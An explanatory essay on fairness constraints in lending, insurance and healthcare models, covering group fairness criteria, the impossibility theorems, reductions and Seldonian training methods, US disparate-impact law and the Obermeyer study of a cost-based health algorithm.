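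Californians still disagree about which factors should count in setting car insurance premiums. In July 2026, a divided court upheld the use of marital status (Rosanes, 2026, *Court upholds marital status as valid auto rating factor in California*). By September, the state was proposing to ban it because unmarried drivers could pay up to $100 more for identical cover (Asperin, 2026, *California moves to ban auto insurance surcharges for single drivers*). A proposed ballot initiative would instead remove the requirement to base premiums primarily on safety record, mileage and experience (Attorney General of California, 2025, *Initiative 25-0012A2*).

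Another proposal, Assembly Bill 311, would let insurers monitor the driving of customers who agree to it in exchange for possible discounts. Data on sudden braking could make premiums depend more on how people drive and less on where they live. CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data for potentially lower insurance* (2026) reports that the Insurance Department and consumer and privacy advocates oppose the bill.

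## Constraining outcomes across groups

A lender's model can follow every rule described so far, ignoring age, never rewarding a missed payment and capping the effect of postcode, and still refuse most young applicants because they differ from older ones in other ways. A group constraint directly limits differences in outcomes between groups, such as differences in approval rates. The lender must first decide which difference to limit, because the main options conflict.

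### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose the lender specialises in people with poor credit, so defaults are common. It has 600 applicants under 30 and 600 aged 30 or over, and refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is at least 0.5. Suppose also that somebody knows how every loan would have turned out.

| | Under 30 | 30 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 180 |
| Would repay | 300 | 420 |
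| Refused, would default | 210 | 126 |
| Refused, would repay | 140 | 84 |
| Approved, would default | 90 | 54 |
| Approved, would repay | 160 | 336 |

In the formulas below, D is 1 if the lender refuses the applicant and 0 if it approves, Y is 1 if the applicant would default and 0 otherwise, S is the score, and G is the applicant's group, either a or b.

Equal approval rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, require

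P(D = 0 | G = a) = P(D = 0 | G = b).

This lender approves 250 of 600 younger applicants (42%) and 390 of 600 older ones (65%), so it fails parity, which requires equal approval rates. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The lender falls short of that threshold too, since the younger group's rate is 64% of the older group's. The paper also mentions two known flaws in parity. A lender could choose carefully among older applicants and at random among younger ones, and still approve both groups at the same rate. And if the groups default at different rates, parity rules out a model that predicts every loan correctly.

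Equal error rates, or equalized odds, avoid both flaws by comparing people whose loans would turn out the same way:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b), and
P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = b).

The first line concerns the false positive rate (FPR), the share of good borrowers the lender refuses. It is 140 out of 300 for the young (47%) and 84 out of 420 for the old (20%). The second line concerns the false negative rate (FNR), the share of defaulters the lender approves, which is 30% in both groups. A real lender can only estimate these rates, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

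Calibration within groups concerns what a score means. For every score s, it requires

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s.

Suppose the model gave a score of 0.60 to everyone the lender refused, 0.36 to the younger applicants it approved and about 0.14 to the older ones. These scores are calibrated, because 60% of the refused applicants in each group would default, as would 36% of the approved younger applicants and about 14% of the approved older ones. For yes-or-no predictions, the nearest equivalent of calibration is equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups. PPV here is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, which is 0.6 in both groups.

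So the same set of decisions passes one test, fails another and half passes the third.

### Training as a game over prices

Agarwal and colleagues' method trains a model under a limit on approval or error rates by reducing the problem to a series of ordinary training runs. It treats the search as a game between a learner, who chooses the model, and an opponent, who sets a price on each possible violation. The learner pays the opponent

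L = error rate + Σ λₖ × (gap k − limit k),

where λₖ is the price of violation k. The learner tries to make L small and the opponent tries to make it large. With approval rates, the game goes as follows.

1. The opponent starts with equal prices on refusing the young too often and on refusing them too rarely, and likewise for the old.
2. The prices become costs on individual training records. If the groups are the same size and the only net price is 0.1, on refusing the young too often, then refusing a young person costs an extra 0.1 of an error and refusing an older one costs 0.1 less.
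3. The learner uses standard software to train the model with the lowest total cost.
4. The opponent measures the gaps in that model's results. It raises the price of any limit the model broke relative to the others, while keeping the total below a cap.
5. The two repeat this until neither could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its average play. The result is the average of all the models trained along the way.

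If the model could see age, step 2 would move the cut-off to 0.55 for the young and 0.45 for the old. But the method needs ages only for training. A finished model that doesn't use age narrows the gap by being more lenient about facts that young applicants tend to share, such as a short credit history. A 50-year-old with a short history also benefits. These facts serve as proxies for age, so a lender using this model relies on proxies even if it objects to them in principle.

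*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, notes that in the Fairlearn toolkit's version, the underlying learning algorithm only has to fit a model and make predictions, and needs no information about the constraint.

The average in step 5 is a random choice among models, as the lender's three candidates from the first section illustrate. A makes 10 errors per 100 applicants with a 15-point gap, B makes 11.6 at exactly the 5-point limit, and C makes 12 with no gap. When the penalty per point of gap is below about 0.133 errors, the learner picks A, which exceeds the limit, so the penalty rises. Above 0.133 the learner picks C, which is under the limit, so the penalty falls. The learner alternates between the two and settles at one round of A for every two of C. A lender that uses A for a random third of applicants and C for the rest has an average gap of 5 points and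 makes 11.3 errors per 100, fewer than B makes with the same gap.

Most applicants would get the same answer from A and C, so the lottery doesn't affect them. For the others, two people with identical files can get different answers, and someone who is refused might succeed by reapplying the next day. People often accept a lottery as a fair way to choose between equal claims. A lottery that decides which of two standards the lender applies to each person is harder to defend to an applicant who asks why she was refused. The lender could instead draw one model at random and use it for everybody. Identical files would then get the same answer, but a third of the time the lender would end up with A and a gap three times the permitted size.

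Agarwal and colleagues offer a deterministic alternative for lenders that would accept more errors or a slightly larger gap. The analyst trains a model for each penalty weight in a grid, then picks one of the models. This works well for two groups, where the search for an approval-rate limit has only one dimension. With four groups, the search has three dimensions for approval rates and six for error rates, which they say would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

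Agarwal and colleagues tested their main method on four data sets, and it generally matched or beat the alternatives. Correcting a model after training removed the gap between groups but sometimes caused more errors. Correction did better in Cruz and Hardt's tests, probably because they corrected the most accurate model of any type, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compared methods built on the same type of model.

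The method can't enforce calibration, because calibration concerns the people who receive a particular score, and that set changes with the model. An approval rate, by contrast, is a share of all young applicants, who are the same people whichever model the learner picks.

### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The philosopher Brian Hedden recounts it in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk, and among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled low-risk. The company behind COMPAS answered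 that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers added that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

Both sides' numbers could be right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the criteria can't all hold when groups reoffend at different rates. The result follows from counting, as in a lending example where a group of N applicants has a default rate, or base rate, of p.

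- There are pN defaulters, and the lender refuses (1 − FNR) × pN of them.
- These make up a share PPV of everyone it refuses, so for each of them it also refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV good borrowers.
- There are (1 − p)N good borrowers in total. Dividing the number refused by this total gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the lender's example, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups. The false positive rate must therefore be 1 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.467 in the group with a base rate of 0.5, and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.200 in the group with a base rate of 0.3. Better software cannot equalise these rates while PPV, FNR and the base rates stay the same.

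The lender can equalise the groups' false positive rates if it accepts a higher false negative rate for the young group. To keep that group's PPV at 0.6 while lowering its false positive rate to 0.2, the lender must refuse 150 young applicants instead of 350. Of the 200 extra people who get loans, 80 repay and 120 default, which raises the young group's false negative rate from 30% to 70%.

The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates, or if PPV is 1 in both groups, meaning that everyone the lender refuses would have defaulted.

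Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered calibration together with two forms of balance, which require that defaulters have the same average score in each group and that good borrowers do too. Call these averages y and x. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

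p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which means x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

At a base rate of 0.5, x must equal 1 − y. At 0.3, it must equal 0.43 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, so that every defaulter scores 1 and every good borrower scores 0. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Requiring only approximate fairness doesn't help much, because an approximate version of the theorem shows that the data must then be close to one of those two cases.

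### Coins, rooms and calibration

Some conclude from these theorems that every decision-maker must be unfair in some way and can only choose how. Hedden argues instead that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness.

In his argument, each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to a random room. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. An algorithm uses each coin's label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm doesn't use the room. Suppose the coins fall as follows, with exactly the expected number of heads.

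| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The rooms have equal base rates, so the theorems don't apply. The algorithm still violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, all except calibration within groups, because Room A has more clear-cut coins, which are easier to predict. He reasons that if the algorithm is perfectly fair, fairness can't require any criterion it violates. Robert Long argues specifically against equal false positive rates in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), objecting that talk of a trade-off between them and calibration assumes that both measures capture something important.

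Hedden acknowledges that his argument has limits. Race and sex affect people's lives and the facts recorded about them, whereas the rooms in his example have no history of oppression and don't affect how the coins land. He accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness and that calibration is probably not enough for fairness.

Calibration isn't enough to make lending fair. The lender could give every young applicant a score of 0.5 and every older one 0.3, the base rates of their groups. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, yet the lender could use them to refuse everyone under 30 without looking at any payment records. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel's two talks at Columbia next week)*, Sharad Goel calls calibration desirable but says it provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable.

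Calibration can also conflict with a ban on using an input. When the lender in an earlier example dropped age from its model, everyone with a short credit history scored 0.375, although the true risk was 0.40 for the young and 0.30 for the old. The lender would have to use age to restore calibration within groups. Hedden considers a similar case, in which the coins have no labels and only the room indicates their bias. He says he would rather give up the ban than calibration.

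Some of Hedden's critics, in a summary of their reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, agree that the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system, but argue that his reasoning doesn't cover most of those in use today, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of them. A credit score gives the default rate among past borrowers who resemble the applicant in whatever ways the lender happened to record. If the lender recorded facts that distinguish good older borrowers from bad ones but do little to distinguish young ones, its choice of questions puts reliable young applicants at a disadvantage. This doesn't happen in Hedden's rooms, because each coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads.

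In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen objects to calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. He argues that people don't consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and that it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different. This is a good objection, but it may only show that people rarely check whether interviewers are calibrated.

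In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a compromise called Spanning, a weaker condition that every calibrated score satisfies and that is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. This reduces the mathematical conflict, but it won't fully satisfy someone who thinks a score of 0.6 should mean the same for everybody.

Hedden's example seems to show that a gap in error rates is not unfair in itself. A lender that finds error rates of 47% for one group and 20% for another still has a reason to investigate, because the gap could come from different default rates, a poor choice of inputs or biased records, and the lender can't tell which from the error rates alone.

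### Parity by making people worse off

A lender can equalise approval rates across age groups by approving more young applicants or by refusing more older ones. The second method can make some people worse off without helping anyone, and it's hard to see what is good about equality achieved that way. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

A profit-seeking lender could easily level down. In the example, it must change its decision on 140 applicants to close the gap. It can approve 140 younger people with a default chance of 0.6, or refuse 140 older people with a default chance of 0.14. If a default loses as much as a repaid loan earns, the extra approvals cost the lender about 28 loans' worth of profit and the extra refusals about 101, so it levels up. If a default loses 1.75 times as much, the approvals cost about 91 and the refusals about 87, so it levels down. It then refuses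 140 older people, about 121 of whom would have repaid, and no additional younger person gets a loan.

Some combinations of fairness criteria almost automatically make predictions less accurate for some people in one group without improving them for the other. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that calibration is compatible with equalising only one kind of error across groups, and that any algorithm that does both is no better than randomising a percentage of an existing model's predictions. In practice, the analyst can meet both criteria by discarding good information about some people in the group that the model predicts better.

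Levelling up can also hurt borrowers. Of the 140 young people who get loans under the more generous policy, 84 default, and they may end up with worse credit and more debt. Goel warns that equalising error rates can harm the groups it was meant to protect.

The most practical answer to the objection is a better constraint. The lender, or its regulator, can require equal approval rates and also require that the older group's rate stay at 65% or above. Agarwal and colleagues' method accepts limits of this form. The lender with costly defaults would then have to approve the 140 young applicants, at an extra cost of about four loans' profit. This works only if someone foresees the problem and is willing to make the lender pay.

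Another answer is that pure levelling down can't happen when the total is fixed. If a college with 50 places rejects one applicant, it admits another. A lender with a fixed amount to lend is in a similar position, but one that can lend less could refuse loans to one group without making more to another.

A third egalitarian reply is that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and worse overall. This defends equality as an idea but gives the lender no reason to turn the 140 people away. The reply is stronger when the older group's advantage was unjust, for instance if past loan officers gave older borrowers extra time to repay, so that their records overstate how reliably they repay. Removing the advantage then at least partly corrects the injustice.

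Hedden would look for a remedy outside the model. He compares the problem to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but burden poorer drivers more. He thinks a city does better to keep the charge and cut income tax for lower earners than to abandon the charge or complicate it with exemptions. A lender can't cut taxes, so his advice is more useful to governments than to the people who train credit models.

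### Many models with similar accuracy

The trade-off between accuracy and equality may be small because many different models can be about equally accurate. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

Suppose the lender can use either of two warning signs, a short credit history or late rent payments, and refuses everyone who has the sign it chooses. Each sign applies to 40% of applicants. For either one, 60% of applicants with the sign would default, compared with 10% of the rest, so the lender makes 22 errors per 100 applicants whichever it uses. But if it uses short credit history, it refuses 60% of young applicants and 20% of older ones. If it uses late rent payments, it refuses 42% of young applicants and 38% of older ones.

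| Warning sign | Errors per 100 | Young refused | Old refused | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 22 | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Late rent | 22 | 42% | 38% | 4 |

Training for accuracy alone could produce either model, and chance patterns in the records might determine which. A limit on the gap would lead training to the model with the smaller gap, without adding errors. The lender would still have to collect rent records, so a search for a better model has to include new inputs as well as new formulas.

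The rent model does worse on calibration. If 40% of the young and 20% of the old default, the credit history model is calibrated in both groups. The rent model's average scores are 0.31 for the young and 0.29 for the old, so it understates the risk of the young and overstates that of the old. The two models are equally accurate overall, and the lender still has to choose between criteria.

Even with a single set of inputs, a lender can close part of a gap in approval rates between groups at little cost if enough of the applicants it refuses are near the cut-off. If a default loses nine times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even on applicants with a 10% chance of default. Approving someone with a 10.5% chance costs it, on average, a twentieth of the profit on a repaid loan. Approving someone with a 30% chance costs 40 times as much.

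Agarwal and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers can often reduce the gap between groups substantially with little loss of accuracy. Almost every method they tested did this, and the models' error rates varied much less than their gaps did. The exception was a Dutch census data set, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious job. The direct way to look for a less discriminatory model is to train candidates with many different penalties on the gap, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and compare their error rates and gaps. But an analyst who tries hundreds of candidates on one small test set may just find one whose gap is small there by chance. Agarwal and colleagues describe training without data on the protected trait as an open problem.

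Multiplicity is uncomfortable for applicants because when two equally accurate models disagree about someone, accuracy can't explain why the lender refused her. The lender needs another reason for choosing its model, and a smaller gap between groups is at least one it can state.

### Disparate impact in American lending

Some of these gaps have legal consequences in the United States under the doctrine of disparate impact. A plaintiff can challenge a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group, without having to prove that the harm was intended. The defendant can respond that the policy serves a legitimate purpose. In the employment cases that shaped the doctrine, the plaintiff could still win by showing that another practice would serve that purpose with less effect on the group. Model multiplicity makes this last step important, because a lender has trouble justifying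 its model when an equally accurate and less discriminatory one is available.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), regulators had interpreted the act as covering it since 1977, relying on a statement in a Senate report that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB now argues that the act lacks the effects-based language that led the Supreme Court to recognise disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Court has never decided whether this act allows them.

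That argument was the basis of the April 2026 rule that removed the effects test. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau had never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

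The bureau has stopped penalising unintended gaps between groups, and the same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes. These programmes are one open way to close such gaps, because a lender may use them to offer loans to a group that would otherwise struggle to get them.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations brought the October lawsuit, and Rouzer reports that they filed it in federal court in Massachusetts. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

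Home loans are different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't overrule that decision. A bank could therefore face such a claim under federal law over its mortgage model, but it is uncertain whether a similar claim over its credit card model would succeed.

The rules also differ by state. On 17 September, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey's disparate-impact rules have been in force since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop them, and its lawyers call them the most expansive and aggressive in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

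*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. That argument fairly describes separate cut-offs for each race. It is less convincing when a lender chooses the model with the smaller racial gap from two equally accurate ones, since neither model uses an applicant's race and every applicant faces the same formula. But the lender did look at race when choosing between the models, and a court that objects to any decision made with racial results in mind could object to that too.

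## What kinds of guarantee a constraint gives

A lender that chooses the model with the smaller approval gap has measured that gap only on past applicants, and next year's applicants may produce a larger one. If the lender instead builds in the rule that a missed payment never lowers anyone's estimated risk, the rule will hold for every future applicant, because it is a provable property of the model. The lender might announce both constraints in the same sentence, although they give different kinds of guarantee.

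### Rules for every applicant and rules for a sample

The proof that a four-corner lattice obeys a direction rule uses only its four stored scores, so the rule holds for any applicant, including one unlike anyone in the file, in a recession or in another country. A ban on using age also holds for any applicant, as does a cap on the distance between the highest and lowest points of the postcode curve.

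An approval gap depends on the applicants as well as the model. Suppose a lender trains on 500 young and 500 older applicants, allows a gap of 10 points, and gets a model exactly at the limit. If the model approves about half of each group, sampling error typically shifts the measured gap by about 3 points either way. The true gap is therefore about as likely to be above 10 points as below, and probably somewhat more likely, because training favoured models whose gap looked small in these records.

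California's ranking of insurance factors has a similar weakness. A factor's weight depends on how many vehicles fall into each category, so a change in an insurer's customers can put the factors out of the required order even if its formula stays the same.

| Restriction | Where it holds after training | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Age is not an input | Every possible applicant | Only a change to the model |
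| Direction rule built into the model's structure | Every possible applicant | Only a change to the model |
| Cap on the range of postcode's curve | Every possible applicant | Only a change to the model |
| Direction rule imposed by a penalty | At best, the training cases | An unusual applicant |
| Cap on a factor's average effect | The customers measured | A change in customers |
| Limit on a gap in approval or error rates | The training cases | Sampling luck or a change in applicants |
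| Counterfactual fairness | Every possible applicant, if the causal model is right | A mistake in the causal model |

A constraint can firmly guarantee something minor. A lender can be certain that its formula leaves out age, even while credit history brings back most of age's effect. It might reasonably prefer to be 95% confident that the gap in approval rates between age groups is small, which requires testing the formula on cases not used in training.

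### Testing a model before releasing it

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built such a test into the training procedure. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user states a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, and the largest acceptable probability of it, δ. The designer of the algorithm must then ensure that

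Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm a produces from them. The lender could set g to the approval gap minus 0.10, and δ to 0.05. Training then goes as follows.

1. The algorithm splits the records into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. It uses D₁ to choose one candidate, looking for a model that is accurate and also likely to pass the coming test. A candidate right at the limit would probably fail, so this step favours models with some room to spare.
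3. It uses D₂ to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate, at confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The user doesn't have to choose a penalty weight such as λ or know the approval gap of any particular model. Thomas and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of ensuring good behaviour from the algorithm's user to its designer.

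The 95% guarantee limits how often the procedure releases an unfair model, which is different from the chance that a released model is unfair. If 1,000 lenders each drew their own records and ran the algorithm, on average at most 50 would get a model that breaks the limit. The rest would include any lenders that got no model. If every candidate model had a true gap slightly above 0.10, up to 50 might pass by luck, and every model in use would be unfair.

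*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), which uses the same kind of test, rules out adjusting a failed candidate and retesting it on the same D₂ because of the multiple comparisons problem. If 20 unfair candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, using nine entrance exam scores to predict grade averages in the first three semesters of university. They measured unfairness as the difference between the average error (predicted minus actual grade) for men and for women. A model may therefore predict higher grades for one sex, as long as it doesn't overestimate that sex's grades more than the other's. A linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were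 too high for men and too low for women. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the average errors within 0.05 of each other, with roughly 95% confidence.

In a second experiment, the models predicted whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, including equal approval rates and equalized odds. Across 250 trials, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five, without much loss of accuracy. Fairlearn, which implements Agarwal and colleagues' method, and another method called Fairness Constraints each produced unfair results under at least one definition. Both always returned a model, whereas the Seldonian algorithms often needed more data to return one.

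The third experiment concerned insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the existing treatment after one to five months of data. Its constraint was relative, requiring that a new treatment be no worse than the current one. A lender could similarly require only that a new model not widen the gap its present model produces, although that accepts whatever gap already exists.

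Thomas and colleagues present all three as proofs of principle, warn against using the resulting models as they stand, and say that the framework doesn't address harms the user didn't anticipate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model trained by another algorithm. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor could still run only the safety test on fresh cases, but it could then only accept or reject the vendor's model.

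### How many cases the test needs

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the same work, names two standard tools for the safety test, Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t-test. Hoeffding's inequality is the stricter of the two. With n independent yes-or-no cases, it guarantees that the observed rate has at most an exp(−2nt²) chance of missing the true rate by more than t in a given direction.

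Suppose the lender wants 95% confidence that the older group's approval rate exceeds the younger group's by no more than 0.10. It can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each group. Setting exp(−2nt²) to 0.025 gives

t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

With 1,000 test cases per group, t is about 0.043. The older group's true rate could be that much higher than observed and the younger group's that much lower, so the true gap could exceed the observed gap by twice t, or 0.086. The candidate passes only if its observed gap is at most 0.10 − 0.086 = 0.014.

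| Test cases per group | Margin | Largest observed gap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.121 | none, unless the young have the higher rate |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

With 1,000 cases per group, the test rejects many good models. If a model approves half of each group, its observed gap will exceed 0.014 about a quarter of the time, so it will fail the test and the lender will get no model. A model with a true gap of 0.05, well within the limit, fails about 95% of the time. The same model almost always passes with 10,000 cases per group.

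The test is also much stricter than it needs to be. With 1,000 cases per group, a model whose true gap is just over 0.10 has less than one chance in 10,000 of passing, far below the permitted 5%. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between the groups, instead of to each group separately, cuts the margin from 0.086 to 0.055 and is just as rigorous. Treating the observed gap as normally distributed cuts it to about 0.037, but this approximation, though good for large samples, is never exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on it quasi-Seldonian. The approximation is probably reasonable for a lender with a thousand cases per group, but if the harm were a fatal overdose, the stricter version would be easier to defend.

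Extra records for the larger group can't make up for too few in the smaller one. If the lender has 10,000 older applicants but only 200 young ones, the young group contributes 0.096 to the margin and the total comes to about 0.11, so the model fails the test even if the measured gap is zero. A limit on how often the lender refuses good borrowers needs even more data, because the test can count only people known to be good borrowers.

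A lender that wants to test several candidates can account for the extra attempts in advance by dividing the permitted chance of error among them. To test 20 candidates on the same 1,000 cases per group, it would allow each a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. The margin then rises to 0.116, and a candidate can pass only if the young have the higher approval rate in the sample.

### When the applicants change

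All of this assumes that the test cases come from the same population as future applicants. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) shows that without this match, an income classifier trained on a US state's 2014 data could become both less accurate and less equal in its results for different groups by 2018.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extended the Seldonian approach to one kind of change, in which some subgroups become more or less common. Suppose the lender approves 65% of older applicants, 70% of young salaried workers and 30% of young gig workers. If 20% of young applicants do gig work, the lender approves 62% of young applicants, a gap of 3 points. If half of them do, it approves 50% and the gap is 15 points, although the model and its approval rate for each kind of applicant haven't changed.

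The Shifty algorithms need no data from the future population. As *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) explains, the user supplies either the new proportions or a range for each. The safety test then calculates its upper bound for that population and returns no model if the bound is too high. If the lender expects gig workers to make up 20% to 30% of young applicants, the worst gap in that range is 7 points, before any allowance for sampling error. The guarantee would then hold for a 10-point limit, but it would lapse if the share passed 37.5%. It would also lapse if gig workers' incomes fell and the lender began to refuse more of them, because that changes the applicants within a subgroup, not just the subgroup's size.

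Other methods cover changes within groups too. *Fairness Transferability* bounds how much a violation can grow if the population changes by no more than a stated amount, whatever the cause. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) bounds a model's errors on every population that is within a stated distance of the original and has the same base rate in all groups. Its experiments checked the bound on 30,000 such populations generated at random. These populations are hypothetical for a lender whose applicant groups default at different rates. Someone also has to choose the distance, and it's hard to predict how much a recession would change a lender's applicants.

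Protection against change can greatly reduce accuracy. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, summarise the original claim that Shifty gives its guarantees without a loss in performance if there is enough training data. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) found a large loss. Shifty achieved low unfairness in every setting, but its accuracy on the COMPAS data stayed close to 50%, about what tossing a coin would give on a yes-or-no question. On Adult, another common data set, its accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the original claim was conditional on having enough data, and the later paper tested Shifty as a rival to another method, using that paper's own measures. But the COMPAS result is a warning that a model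 can pass a fairness test by hardly distinguishing between people, since that leaves hardly any gap between groups.

### A guarantee about the recorded target

Error rates and calibration compare a model's output with recorded outcomes, so they measure the wrong thing if the records do. In the Brazilian experiment, for example, the guarantee concerned errors in predicting grades. If lecturers had marked women too harshly, a model could still satisfy the constraint by predicting women's unfair marks as accurately as it predicted men's marks.

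The best-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and many use commercial software to decide whom to enrol. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, cite an industry estimate that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. They studied one of the most widely used tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

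The software did not use race. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care the following year. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. Among patients with the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit of calibration against recorded costs would have found little wrong.

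Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function at the same score. This was because hospitals and insurers spent less on them. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so a model that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and that distrust and doctors' biases may play a part.

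A simulation to estimate the effect on enrolment replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, without race, changing only what each model predicted. "Avoidable cost" in the table means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

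| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model predicted the other models' targets reasonably well, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown that total cost was a bad choice. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

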